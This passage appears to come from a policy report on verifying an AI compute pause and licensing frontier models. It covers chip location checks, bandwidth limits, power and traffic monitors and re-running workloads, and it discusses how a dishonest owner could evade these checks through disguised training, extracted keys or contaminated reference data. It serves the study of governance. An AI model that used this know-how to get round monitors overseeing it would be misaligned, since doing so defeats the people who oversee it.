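An inspector who read the owner's code could usually tell whether the work was permitted, without any new technology. But the code and the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) may be the most valuable things the owner has. Scher and Thiergart expect that if governments take over AI development, they will guard this information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. The ideal device would therefore show the inspector whether the work is permitted and nothing else. Inspectors would also need to be confident that the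 owner can't falsify its readings, and the owner would need to be confident that it isn't a spying device.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate two questions about a known data centre: whether the work its owner declared took place as described, and whether the machines did anything else. The second is harder to answer because the owner has to prove that something didn't happen.

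A deep pause mostly avoids both questions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and treats a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback wherever monitoring leaves doubt. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert who posts as David (in Somerville), similarly concludes that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would allow them to turn back on. Governments would need the devices at the end of a pause, and before then for any machines they left running for safety research.

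### Timing a signal to find a chip

The simplest device checks only where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 ÷ 2

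If a chip answers a server over fibre within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, which can only make a chip seem further away. If an owner declared a chip in Singapore but moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the chip would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A cautious inspector would allow for radio links, which are about 50 percent faster than fibre, but Shanghai would still be too far away for a 10-millisecond reply. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, but only to a region, not a building.

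The method depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in March 2026, warns that current chips were not built to keep such a key from a well-resourced attacker. Scher and Thiergart therefore estimate that location checks are two to four years away, while Avellar expected the US export agency to have them running in about one year. Avellar is planning for smugglers and dishonest buyers, while Scher and Thiergart are planning for a government that would spend billions of dollars on cheating.

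### Slowing the links between chips

Thousands of chips can train one model together only if they constantly exchange large amounts of data. Usually, each group of chips works on different training examples and then shares its gradients, which are the corrections it has calculated for the model's weights. Answering questions takes far less communication, because a model can run on a few dozen chips and send out only text.

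Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference. Technicians would divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors would check the cabling, and cameras would show whether anyone changed it. The inspectors would not need to see any code. The slow links would physically limit what the machines can do, so nobody would have to interpret measurements.

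For a model with 100 billion weights, one full exchange of gradients at two bytes per weight is 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes over a link that carries one gigabit a second. A large training run needs many thousands of these exchanges. The same link could carry about 600,000 words or word fragments a second, even with 200 bytes of formatting added to each, which is roughly what commercial AI services add.

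Scher and Thiergart think governments could have bandwidth limits working in less than a year with existing equipment, which makes them one of the best options for a short pause. But a limit loose enough to allow images and video might also allow some training. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less communication between sites, which makes any given limit less effective.

A pod can also train a model by itself. At the speeds used earlier for the register, 128 H100s would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, but would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Slow links would therefore work well against the largest training runs but poorly for enforcing a limit as low as the draft's.

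### Reading the power supply

Power use changes with the type of work a chip is doing, and a sensor outside the machine can measure it without seeing any data. Identifying the work from power use alone is unreliable, because every data centre has different hardware and software. Scher and Thiergart suggest first recording a reference while the owner runs permitted work and an inspector checks the code. After that, the inspector needs only the sensor, which raises an alarm if the readings depart from the reference. They estimate that this method is less than two years away.

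In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson tested whether the current supplied to an AI chip can reveal undeclared training. Kimpson placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures the current in a cable from outside, around the chip's supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). The monitoring software learned only from idling and inference, then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. When the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the software caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

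In April 2026, Ansari noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's figure of one false alarm in 8.8 hours starts to fill that gap, though one alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If each chip in a 10,000-chip data centre had its own monitor with that false-alarm rate, inspectors would face about 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any alarm.

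The reference recording is also a weak point. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the monitor sounded an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice. But if the recording was contaminated, hidden training could go on without setting off an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely and repeat it whenever the owner changed the software.

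A month earlier, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record can't rule out, as a fraction of the declared machine's capacity. On Nvidia's A100 chips the worst case was 1.16, so the record alone rules out almost nothing. A disguised schedule that used the same amount of energy could hide at least 0.41 of that capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and the owner accepted other restrictions, the fraction fell to 0.059.

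The two studies are compatible because Kimpson's monitor detected five known disguises on hardware it had already seen, while the October calculation covers the best disguise anyone could devise. A government trying to cheat would look for a better disguise than those five. Power sensors can therefore detect changes for inspectors to investigate, but they can't show on their own how much computing took place.

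### Fingerprinting the traffic

A secretly trained model is of little use to its owner if it can't leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a monitor for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through the monitor.
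2. The monitor standardises the timing and addressing details of each message, since an owner could use these to conceal information.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data but would change if the data did.
4. It sends the hash to the inspectors and keeps no copy of the contents, which the owner must store.
5. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that the declared work really produced them.

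Inspectors need to check only a small sample. If an owner misreports one record in a thousand, inspectors who check 3,200 records at random have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

The hashes travel through an optical fibre, and a passive splitter sends the same light to both sides, so the owner can see exactly what the inspectors receive. Neither government has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique gives enough assurance that a chip is free of hidden changes when the attacker is highly capable. Owners can't repair such a flaw with a software update either, so it is better to avoid needing a trusted processor than to try to secure one.

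The monitor would stop the results of secret work from leaving through the cables, but it would not stop the work itself. Inspectors would still have to watch the building to prevent anyone from carrying data out or installing another connection. Owners would have to store huge amounts of traffic for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues are also planning monitors on the links between chips to record the data used in the computation. Baker and colleagues list analyzing that data as an unsolved problem, because nobody has yet shown how to use it to confirm that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

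Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They want the design to work for data centres with 100,000 accelerators or more, where a single external link can carry millions of messages a second. It would take much longer to show that the device works at that scale without slowing the service or creating new security problems.

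### Re-running the work in a jointly trusted data centre

Inspectors can check a declared computation by rerunning part of it. During training, the owner logs the program, the data, the settings and regular copies of the model. Early on, the owner gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each entry, which works like the hashes above, so that any later change to the log can be detected. The inspectors choose segments at random, and a separate computer reruns them and compares the results with the log.

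Re-running a sample of a training run takes much less computing than repeating the whole run. A 100-day run contains 144,000 one-minute segments. Re-running 299 of them uses about 0.2 percent of the original computing and gives a 95 percent chance of catching an owner who falsified 1 percent of the segments. A facility with one hundredth as many chips as the original cluster could finish the check in three weeks.

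This facility has to handle the most sensitive data either country has, so neither country would let the other run it alone. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford AI governance initiative, July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that the two countries build, maintain and guard it together. Each would inspect all the hardware and software before use, and both would monitor the building continuously afterwards. The data would arrive encrypted. Neither country could read it, and the facility would release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the segment matched the log.

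Nobody has built such a data centre, and the parties would have to agree where to put it. A government might reasonably worry about its secrets if the agreement collapsed while the machines were on the other side's territory. A third country could host the facility, but both governments would have to trust its security. The facility could be quite small at first, so building it would probably be easier than persuading two intelligence services that it is safe.

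Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips can produce slightly different results each time, for example when they add the same numbers in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, but a wide margin gives a dishonest owner room to hide something. A log can also be accurate but misleading if the owner designed the program or the data to pass the check. Baker and colleagues call for tests that detect this. Scher and Thiergart estimate that methods for re-running computations will take one to five years to develop.

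Mathematical proofs might eventually replace some of the re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced each answer, without having to show the customer the model. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help check compliance with rules on pacing AI. They would show which model produced an answer, but not what the company's other chips were doing, so an inspector would still need monitors or logs for the rest of the data centre.

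### Secure modules beside the chip

Another device would be a small, secure processor inside the server, sealed with an AI chip in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tries to open it. The processor would monitor the chip's traffic or take snapshots of its memory, compare them with the work the owner had declared, and report only whether they matched. It could also count operations, limit which other chips the AI chip could communicate with, or require a regularly renewed licence, as Buterin's approval chip would. An international authority could change the rules later without replacing the hardware.

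Researchers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A successful version would do the work of several other devices, and inspectors might not need to know where a chip was. But both governments would have to rely entirely on one component. If either government altered the processor during production, it might be able to falsify reports or spy on the owner. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow a chip down by handling all its traffic.

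Companies could instead build the checks into the AI chip itself. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 security blocks spread across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would equal about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The H100 also has counters that record its operations and memory use, but they were designed for finding faults, and software can access them. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined opponent, though they might be good enough for a regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

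Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it and can certify which program is running. Harack and colleagues propose two approaches, one based on this feature and the other on network monitors. They think the first would be the fastest to introduce because the hardware exists. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful because they don't think existing chips are secure against a powerful state that has physical access to them. Both could be right if governments first used the feature where the risk of sophisticated tampering was low, or in buildings that inspectors already watched.

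*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a gradual route to international use. A government would start with its own secure data centres or with foreign ones that depend on its chip exports. Later, frontier AI companies would adopt the modules, followed by other data centres where those companies might run secret projects. This would give engineers experience with real installations. But rival governments might refuse to rely on the early hardware, because they would have had no chance to inspect how it was made.

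Ansari argues that all these devices should be judged by a more modest standard than being tamper-proof, which is that tampering leaves evidence an inspector will find. The IAEA's seals work this way. The standard suits a regime with regular visits, but it offers less protection if an owner could do serious damage between visits.

### Adding up the evidence

No device has to cover everything. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the chips' owner adds up the chip time that inspectors have confirmed as harmless and shows that too little remains for a violation.

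Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days. The draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is 3.9 percent of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the computing to rule out a forbidden run. Over a year they would have to account for 99.7 percent, because a hidden run could use a little capacity each day. Kimpson and colleagues reached 0.059 with re-running, which would still leave too much of the computing unexplained.

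Compute totals are also uncertain because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that its owner declares as 10²⁵ FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, and inspectors need to know whether the extra computation was repetition or something else.

Larsen and Dean apply a similar method to their plan for pacing AI companies. Each company would log every job with the type of chip, the hours used and the purpose, and auditors would check the log. Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be enough to confirm a cut as large as the one in their example, where capabilities research falls from about two thirds of a company's compute to about a fifth, but not to rule out a single large run. If a company had a million H100s, an unaccounted 6 percent of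 them could complete a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 17 days.

A low limit is therefore much harder to verify than a high one, whether inspectors use accounting or slow links. Negotiators who consider only safety benefits might choose a limit that nobody can verify. They could accept a higher limit for the first months after a pause and lower it as the devices improved, but more efficient training methods would make each permitted run more capable in the meantime.

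Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of evidence: security features in chips, network monitors, physical sensors paired with re-running computations, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect a violation independently, so that a chip owner would have to defeat all six at once to hide one. The last three could start with little preparation, though Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective they would be. They expect states could get around the first three, which are technical, until researchers have made substantial progress.

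The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare reflect this uncertainty and still rely mainly on inspectors. Seven include inspectors on site, but only four include monitoring devices on or around the chips, and three include re-running.

### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

The IAEA combines several types of evidence. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the agency uses to judge a country's nuclear programme. For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent for AI models and for computing power, and assessed whether it would be technically, institutionally and politically feasible and how soon it could start.

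Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | What it does | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Collects news, papers, company announcements and other public material twice a day, for analysts to check | A public database of chip shipments, model releases, research and leaks | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Lets states share more than the rules require, such as extra trade data | Companies publish summaries of their computing use, test results and outside audits | Medium |
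| Physical Inventory Listing | Gives an itemised account of all nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The database scores highly because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting depends on companies' goodwill, although many already publish some of this information when they release a model. The hardware list scores low because no existing authority could demand it.

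Krawec's low score is for AI governance as it is now. A compute pause would change that judgement, because any government able to switch off most of the world's chips could also order their owners to list them. The hardware list is essentially the register, and is technically one of the easier tools to copy.

Many of the IAEA's other tools measure nuclear material, and chips have no equivalent of radioactivity. The agency's practice of comparing sources is easier to apply to chips. Its analysts check what a country declares against what inspectors find and what outsiders report. A power reading that means little by itself could become important if it conflicted with a company's log and an inspector's chip count. This analysis requires trained people and a shared database, both of which governments could prepare before any of the new devices were ready.

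### Why the estimates differ

Scher and Thiergart give the most detailed timetable, but their estimates date from November 2024, and researchers have since made progress on some of the methods.

| Method | Estimated development time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Under 1 year | None needed, as the method uses existing equipment |
| Slow links between pods | Under 1 year | Still depends on how little communication training needs |
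| Power readings compared with a reference | Under 2 years | Kimpson's test in November 2026 worked on a small scale |
| Location by signal delay | 2–4 years | Avellar expects checks on exports in about a year |
| Re-running in a trusted data centre | 1–5 years | Anthropic's proofs could replace part of it |
| Secure modules that classify work | 2–5 years | Ansari still rated on-chip counting as a research problem in April 2026 |

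Harack and colleagues sound more optimistic. They think engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused effort. But they expect a complete system for regulating data centres to take a few years, and in one table they rate such regulation as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious work. They also say that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of installing network monitors at scale. The "several months" is best read as the time needed to put one simple device into use under favourable conditions.

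Ansari's time estimates are the longest because they cover new chips. They come from an earlier study that estimated 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for the chips to become common. Baker and colleagues give no timetable, but they list the problems that researchers have to solve first and call for pilot projects and red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a device before anyone relies on it.

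Most of the disagreement therefore comes from whether people are counting a working prototype, a device that can withstand a hostile government, or a network that covers most of the world's chips. Years may pass between these achievements. The prototypes of 2026 provide good evidence about the first but little evidence about the other two.

The field is also small, but there are more people to recruit than Perrigo described. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on the subject in May, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). A government could probably shorten the research stage considerably with money and staff. AI systems might speed up the design work too, though the other side would then want to check what the AI had designed.

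### Old data centres and new chips

Governments could fit devices to existing data centres or wait for new chips with built-in checks. Sensors, network monitors and slow links go outside the chip, so technicians could add them to machines already in service. A secure module is harder to add, because someone has to enclose each chip or server. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a simple module for confirming location would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Modules that check what a chip is doing would take longer.

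New chips might eventually be more secure, but they would take at least 18 months to develop. Like Buterin's approval chip, they would then need about 25 months to make up 90 percent of the world's AI compute, even with rapid growth. The total is more than three and a half years, well beyond even a two-year pause. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and that companies such as Nvidia and Huawei would probably have to help with the design. A simpler device can be made in an older type of factory that both countries can monitor.

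Engineers have to complete some of the steps in order, however many of them a government hires:

1. Designers have to settle what the device measures and what it reports.
2. Security experts from both sides then study the design and try to defeat it. They can't do this properly while the design is still changing.
3. Factories produce the approved version. If they start earlier, a flaw found in review could turn millions of devices into scrap.
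4. Inspectors confirm that the finished devices match the design. They could take apart a random sample of a few hundred from each batch.
5. Technicians install the devices at sites that the register has identified, and inspectors seal them.

Some of the work can overlap. During the review, governments could choose a site for the trusted data centre, order ordinary components and train technicians. They could also test early versions in a few data centres, as long as nobody relied on the results. But experts are quite likely to find a serious flaw in a new security device, which would then have to be redesigned, so a realistic timetable needs to leave time for a second design.

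Installing the enclosures looks manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, which would need about 2.5 million enclosures if each covered a server with eight chips. A technician who fitted four a day could install 1,000 in a year, so about 2,500 technicians could finish in 12 months. Making 2.5 million enclosures that two rival governments both trust would be much harder.

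During a pause, technicians could install devices across whole data centres without interrupting anyone's business, because opening a server that is already off costs its owner very little. This would help most if the devices were ready when the pause began. If engineers began designing them on the first day of a one-year pause, the first data centres would probably restart with slow links, power sensors and detailed logs, and with inspectors who were allowed to see more than the owners would like. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology. Owners would then have a good reason to want the devices finished, since better devices would let inspectors see less.

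## Licences to train and release frontier models

Someone has to decide which work a data centre may do, even when inspectors and monitoring devices can report what it is doing. A licensing law requires a company to show that its plans are safe enough before it proceeds, whereas most product laws let a company sell a product until a regulator or court finds it harmful. A compute pause already forbids nearly all large-scale AI work, and licensing would let that work resume one project at a time.

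### How a licence works

If a company wanted to train a new model after the pause, a complete licensing system would take it through these steps:

1. A statute forbids anyone to train a covered model without approval.
2. The statute or a regulation defines the scope. It might cover training runs above a FLOP threshold, or all frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable in existence.
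3. The company applies. It describes the planned run, its security and the tests it will carry out, and officials have a fixed number of days to reply.
4. A deciding body compares the application with published criteria. It can approve the run, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as stopping halfway for a test.
5. Inspectors check that the company does what it described.
6. A company that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a court.
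7. A company that trains without a licence or breaks its conditions faces penalties, which could include losing its chips.

According to an article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, licensing could be an effective way to regulate frontier AI, but loopholes, vague requirements or a technically incompetent agency could leave critical gaps.

A government could require a licence to hold chips, to train a model or to release one. These would control different things.

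| Licence | What the regulator can examine | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| To hold chips | The owner's identity, the register entry and the security of the site | What the owner does with the chips |
| To train a model | The plan, the compute budget and test results from earlier models | Abilities that nobody predicted, and models trained below the threshold |
| To release a model | The finished model | Theft or loss of control before release |

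A licence to hold chips would need little beyond the register and could start during the pause. Release licences could come next, because companies already have finished models that assessors can test. Training licences are the hardest to decide, since the regulator has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a dispute over whether to regulate AI models themselves or only their uses. Supporters of regulating uses want developers to be free to experiment, while supporters of regulating models want the burden to fall on developers rather than users. After a compute pause there is a strong case for regulating models, because a company can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before anyone outside the company has used it.

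A new regulator would also face a queue. If 40 models were waiting when applications opened, and ten teams of assessors needed six weeks for each model, the last company would get its answer after 24 weeks. The regulator would therefore have to open applications more than five months before the chips came back on. To run their tests, its assessors would need some of the 1 to 10 percent of compute still running during the pause.

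### Five regulators set up in a hurry

Governments have created several regulators soon after a war, an attack or an accident. The months in this table count from the political decision.

| Regulator | Political decision | Legal mandate | First operation | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission | October 1945 | August 1946 (10 months) | January 1947 (15 months) | First permits for private power reactors in May 1956 (over 10 years) |
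| US airport security | September 2001 | November 2001 (2 months) | February 2002 (5 months) | November 2002, at passenger checkpoints (14 months) |
| US audit regulator | July 2002 | July 2002 (2 weeks) | Limited inspections in 2003 (about a year) | American firms registered by October 2003 (15 months); first full inspections in China in 2022 (20 years) |
| US rules on dangerous pathogens | October 2001 | June 2002 (8 months) | February 2003 (16 months) | November 2003, partly with provisional certificates (25 months) |
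| Japan's nuclear regulator | August 2011 | June 2012 (10 months) | Opened in September 2012 (13 months); first approval in September 2014 (37 months) | Not reached; some reviews unfinished after more than a decade |

On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, along with its workforce of about 4,000 government workers and 38,000 contractors' employees. It could therefore operate from its first day, but it also inherited the job of making weapons, and a 1954 law required it both to promote private nuclear power and to license it. Many people came to doubt that it could judge an industry it was promoting, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the licensing to a separate body.

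After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved airport screening from the airlines' contractors to a new federal agency. The agency took over in February 2002 and replaced the contractors' screeners with more than 50,000 federal ones by that November, as the law required. Many started work before their background checks were finished, and by mid-2003 the agency had dismissed about 1,200 over what the checks found. The cost of its recruitment contract rose from $104 million to more than $700 million. In covert tests over the next few years, the federal screeners did about as badly as the private screeners who remained at a few airports.

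Congress created the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The law gave the board 270 days to get ready and funded it through a levy on listed companies, so it didn't have to wait for a budget from Congress. Its first chairman resigned within weeks of his appointment, but the board still met its deadline, partly because in April 2003 it adopted the accounting profession's own auditing standards as a temporary measure. Some were still in force 20 years later.

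The pathogen rules followed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in late 2001. Since 1997, laboratories had needed to register only if they sent or received certain dangerous organisms. The new law required every laboratory that held them to register, and everyone with access to them to pass an FBI check. Officials already had a list of organisms and an office that dealt with it. They issued interim rules in December 2002 without inviting comments first, and the rules took effect the following February. The FBI couldn't finish its checks by the November deadline, so officials gave laboratories provisional certificates to keep them open.

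Japan's experience after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 is the closest precedent for the end of a compute pause, because nearly all the country's reactors were off and each needed approval to restart. The old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured it. Japan set up a new authority. Most of its staff came from the bodies it replaced, but it wrote much tougher safety standards, which took effect in July 2013. The authority expected each review to take about six months, but the first took 14, and Japan had no nuclear power for nearly two years.

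The American regulators that started work quickly had taken over existing rules or staff, and they usually had to fix the resulting problems later. Japan's authority kept the staff but replaced the rules, and companies waited far longer for decisions. A US regulator for AI could borrow staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which has tested some models before release since 2024. But most of the rules it could borrow are safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. Adopting these policies would let licensing start on time, but the audit board's experience suggests they could stay in force for decades unless the law set a date for replacing them.

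### The rules in force in 2026

The United States already has something close to a release licence, although no statute creates one. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Reddy describes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order told security agencies to build a classified benchmark that measures what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and then to design a framework through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review, with government access up to 30 days before release. The order says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out, however, that a mandatory system would need this kind of benchmark.

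Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. The controls made both models unavailable to the public until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch less than two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

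This was extremely fast, but it lacked most of the steps of a licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision, and that officials had no formal test or agreed threshold. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company can't easily prepare an application or challenge a refusal under criteria it hasn't seen.

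The legal basis is also weak. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made licensing mandatory without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review finds that export-control law does not fit licensing well. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

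Even with a statute, a US licensing system might have to satisfy the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime regardless. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Deadlines and court review would improve AI licensing, but if judges also required the government to prove that a model was dangerous, they would remove one of the main advantages of licensing. The problem is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no regulator can recall. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate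 them.

Three states have laws on frontier AI, but none requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These laws would give a federal regulator a list of companies and some safety documents to start from.

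The European Union's AI Act has stronger sanctions but has taken longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but it can order a company to withdraw one and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards for applying them weren't ready. A compute pause could likewise end with a licensing law in force but no finished criteria for applying it.

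China has moved faster than the United States. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, the final version took effect that August, and the first approved chatbots opened to the public at the end of that month. The rules work much like a release licence, but they deal mainly with what a chatbot may say, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Neither country requires a licence to train a model, but China has more experience deciding on applications.

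### Proposals for a federal licence

Amodei asked for a slower pace in his September essay, and in his November essay he turned that request into five principles for legislation. The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training or internally using a new frontier model, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
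- Outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could extend this waiting period substantially.
- An agency would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

This is a large change from Amodei's June proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued for a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory tests for models above a compute threshold and the power to block their deployment. That power would have covered four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The November version would also let the government stop a model before it is trained.

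Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reads the powers to test and block as "something close to a license to train". They differ from a licence in that a company can go ahead unless the regulator blocks it, whereas a company that needs a licence must wait for approval. An understaffed regulator would let dangerous projects through if it relied on blocking, and would hold up harmless ones if it had to license them. In the months after a pause, when the regulator would be new and short of staff, a licence would be the safer choice for the largest training runs. A power to block might be enough for everything else.

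In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government this power but doubts that any procedure can prevent contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. Lifland, who works with Larsen and Dean at the AI Futures Project, would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. A regulator can measure compute without having to argue about whether safety has kept up with capability. After a compute pause, governments would already have the register and inspectors that a cap requires, so they could start with caps and add capability criteria as the tests improve.

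Lifland's group also estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The group stresses that these figures are very uncertain. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days for its own models, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets as a sign of commercial pressure. In Lifland's model, 14 days would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively.

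Several other proposals could supply parts of a licensing system. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This approach suits a training licence because an inspector can check whether a company followed an approved process even when nobody can predict what the model will be able to do. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The framework bases this scale on the categories that regulators use for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

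OpenAI is more cautious about compulsion. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, would build a national framework on the state laws and make CAISI the main federal body for frontier AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on that plan, objects that the plan lists obligations that have to come in sequence and leaves their prerequisites unstated. Licensing in general also has a prerequisite, because it depends on safety standards. A government that passed a licensing law in the first month of a pause could spend the rest of the pause writing the standards.

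Congress can act quickly after a shock, as it did in 2001 and 2002. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, though the bill would need the president's signature. A president who had agreed to switch off most of the country's AI chips would presumably be willing to sign some AI bill.

### Who would influence the regulator

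Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Dave Karpf, who studies the public statements of technology executives, raises the problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the head of the company that is winning the race. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of capture before.

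A licence could protect large companies from competition, because a newcomer would have to pay for the application and wait for an answer. Limiting the rules to companies near the frontier would spare small firms most of this burden, though newcomers would still face it just as they were catching up. A bigger danger is probably that the large companies would influence the licensing criteria, since they know the most about the technology, employ most of the experts and have already written their own safety policies.

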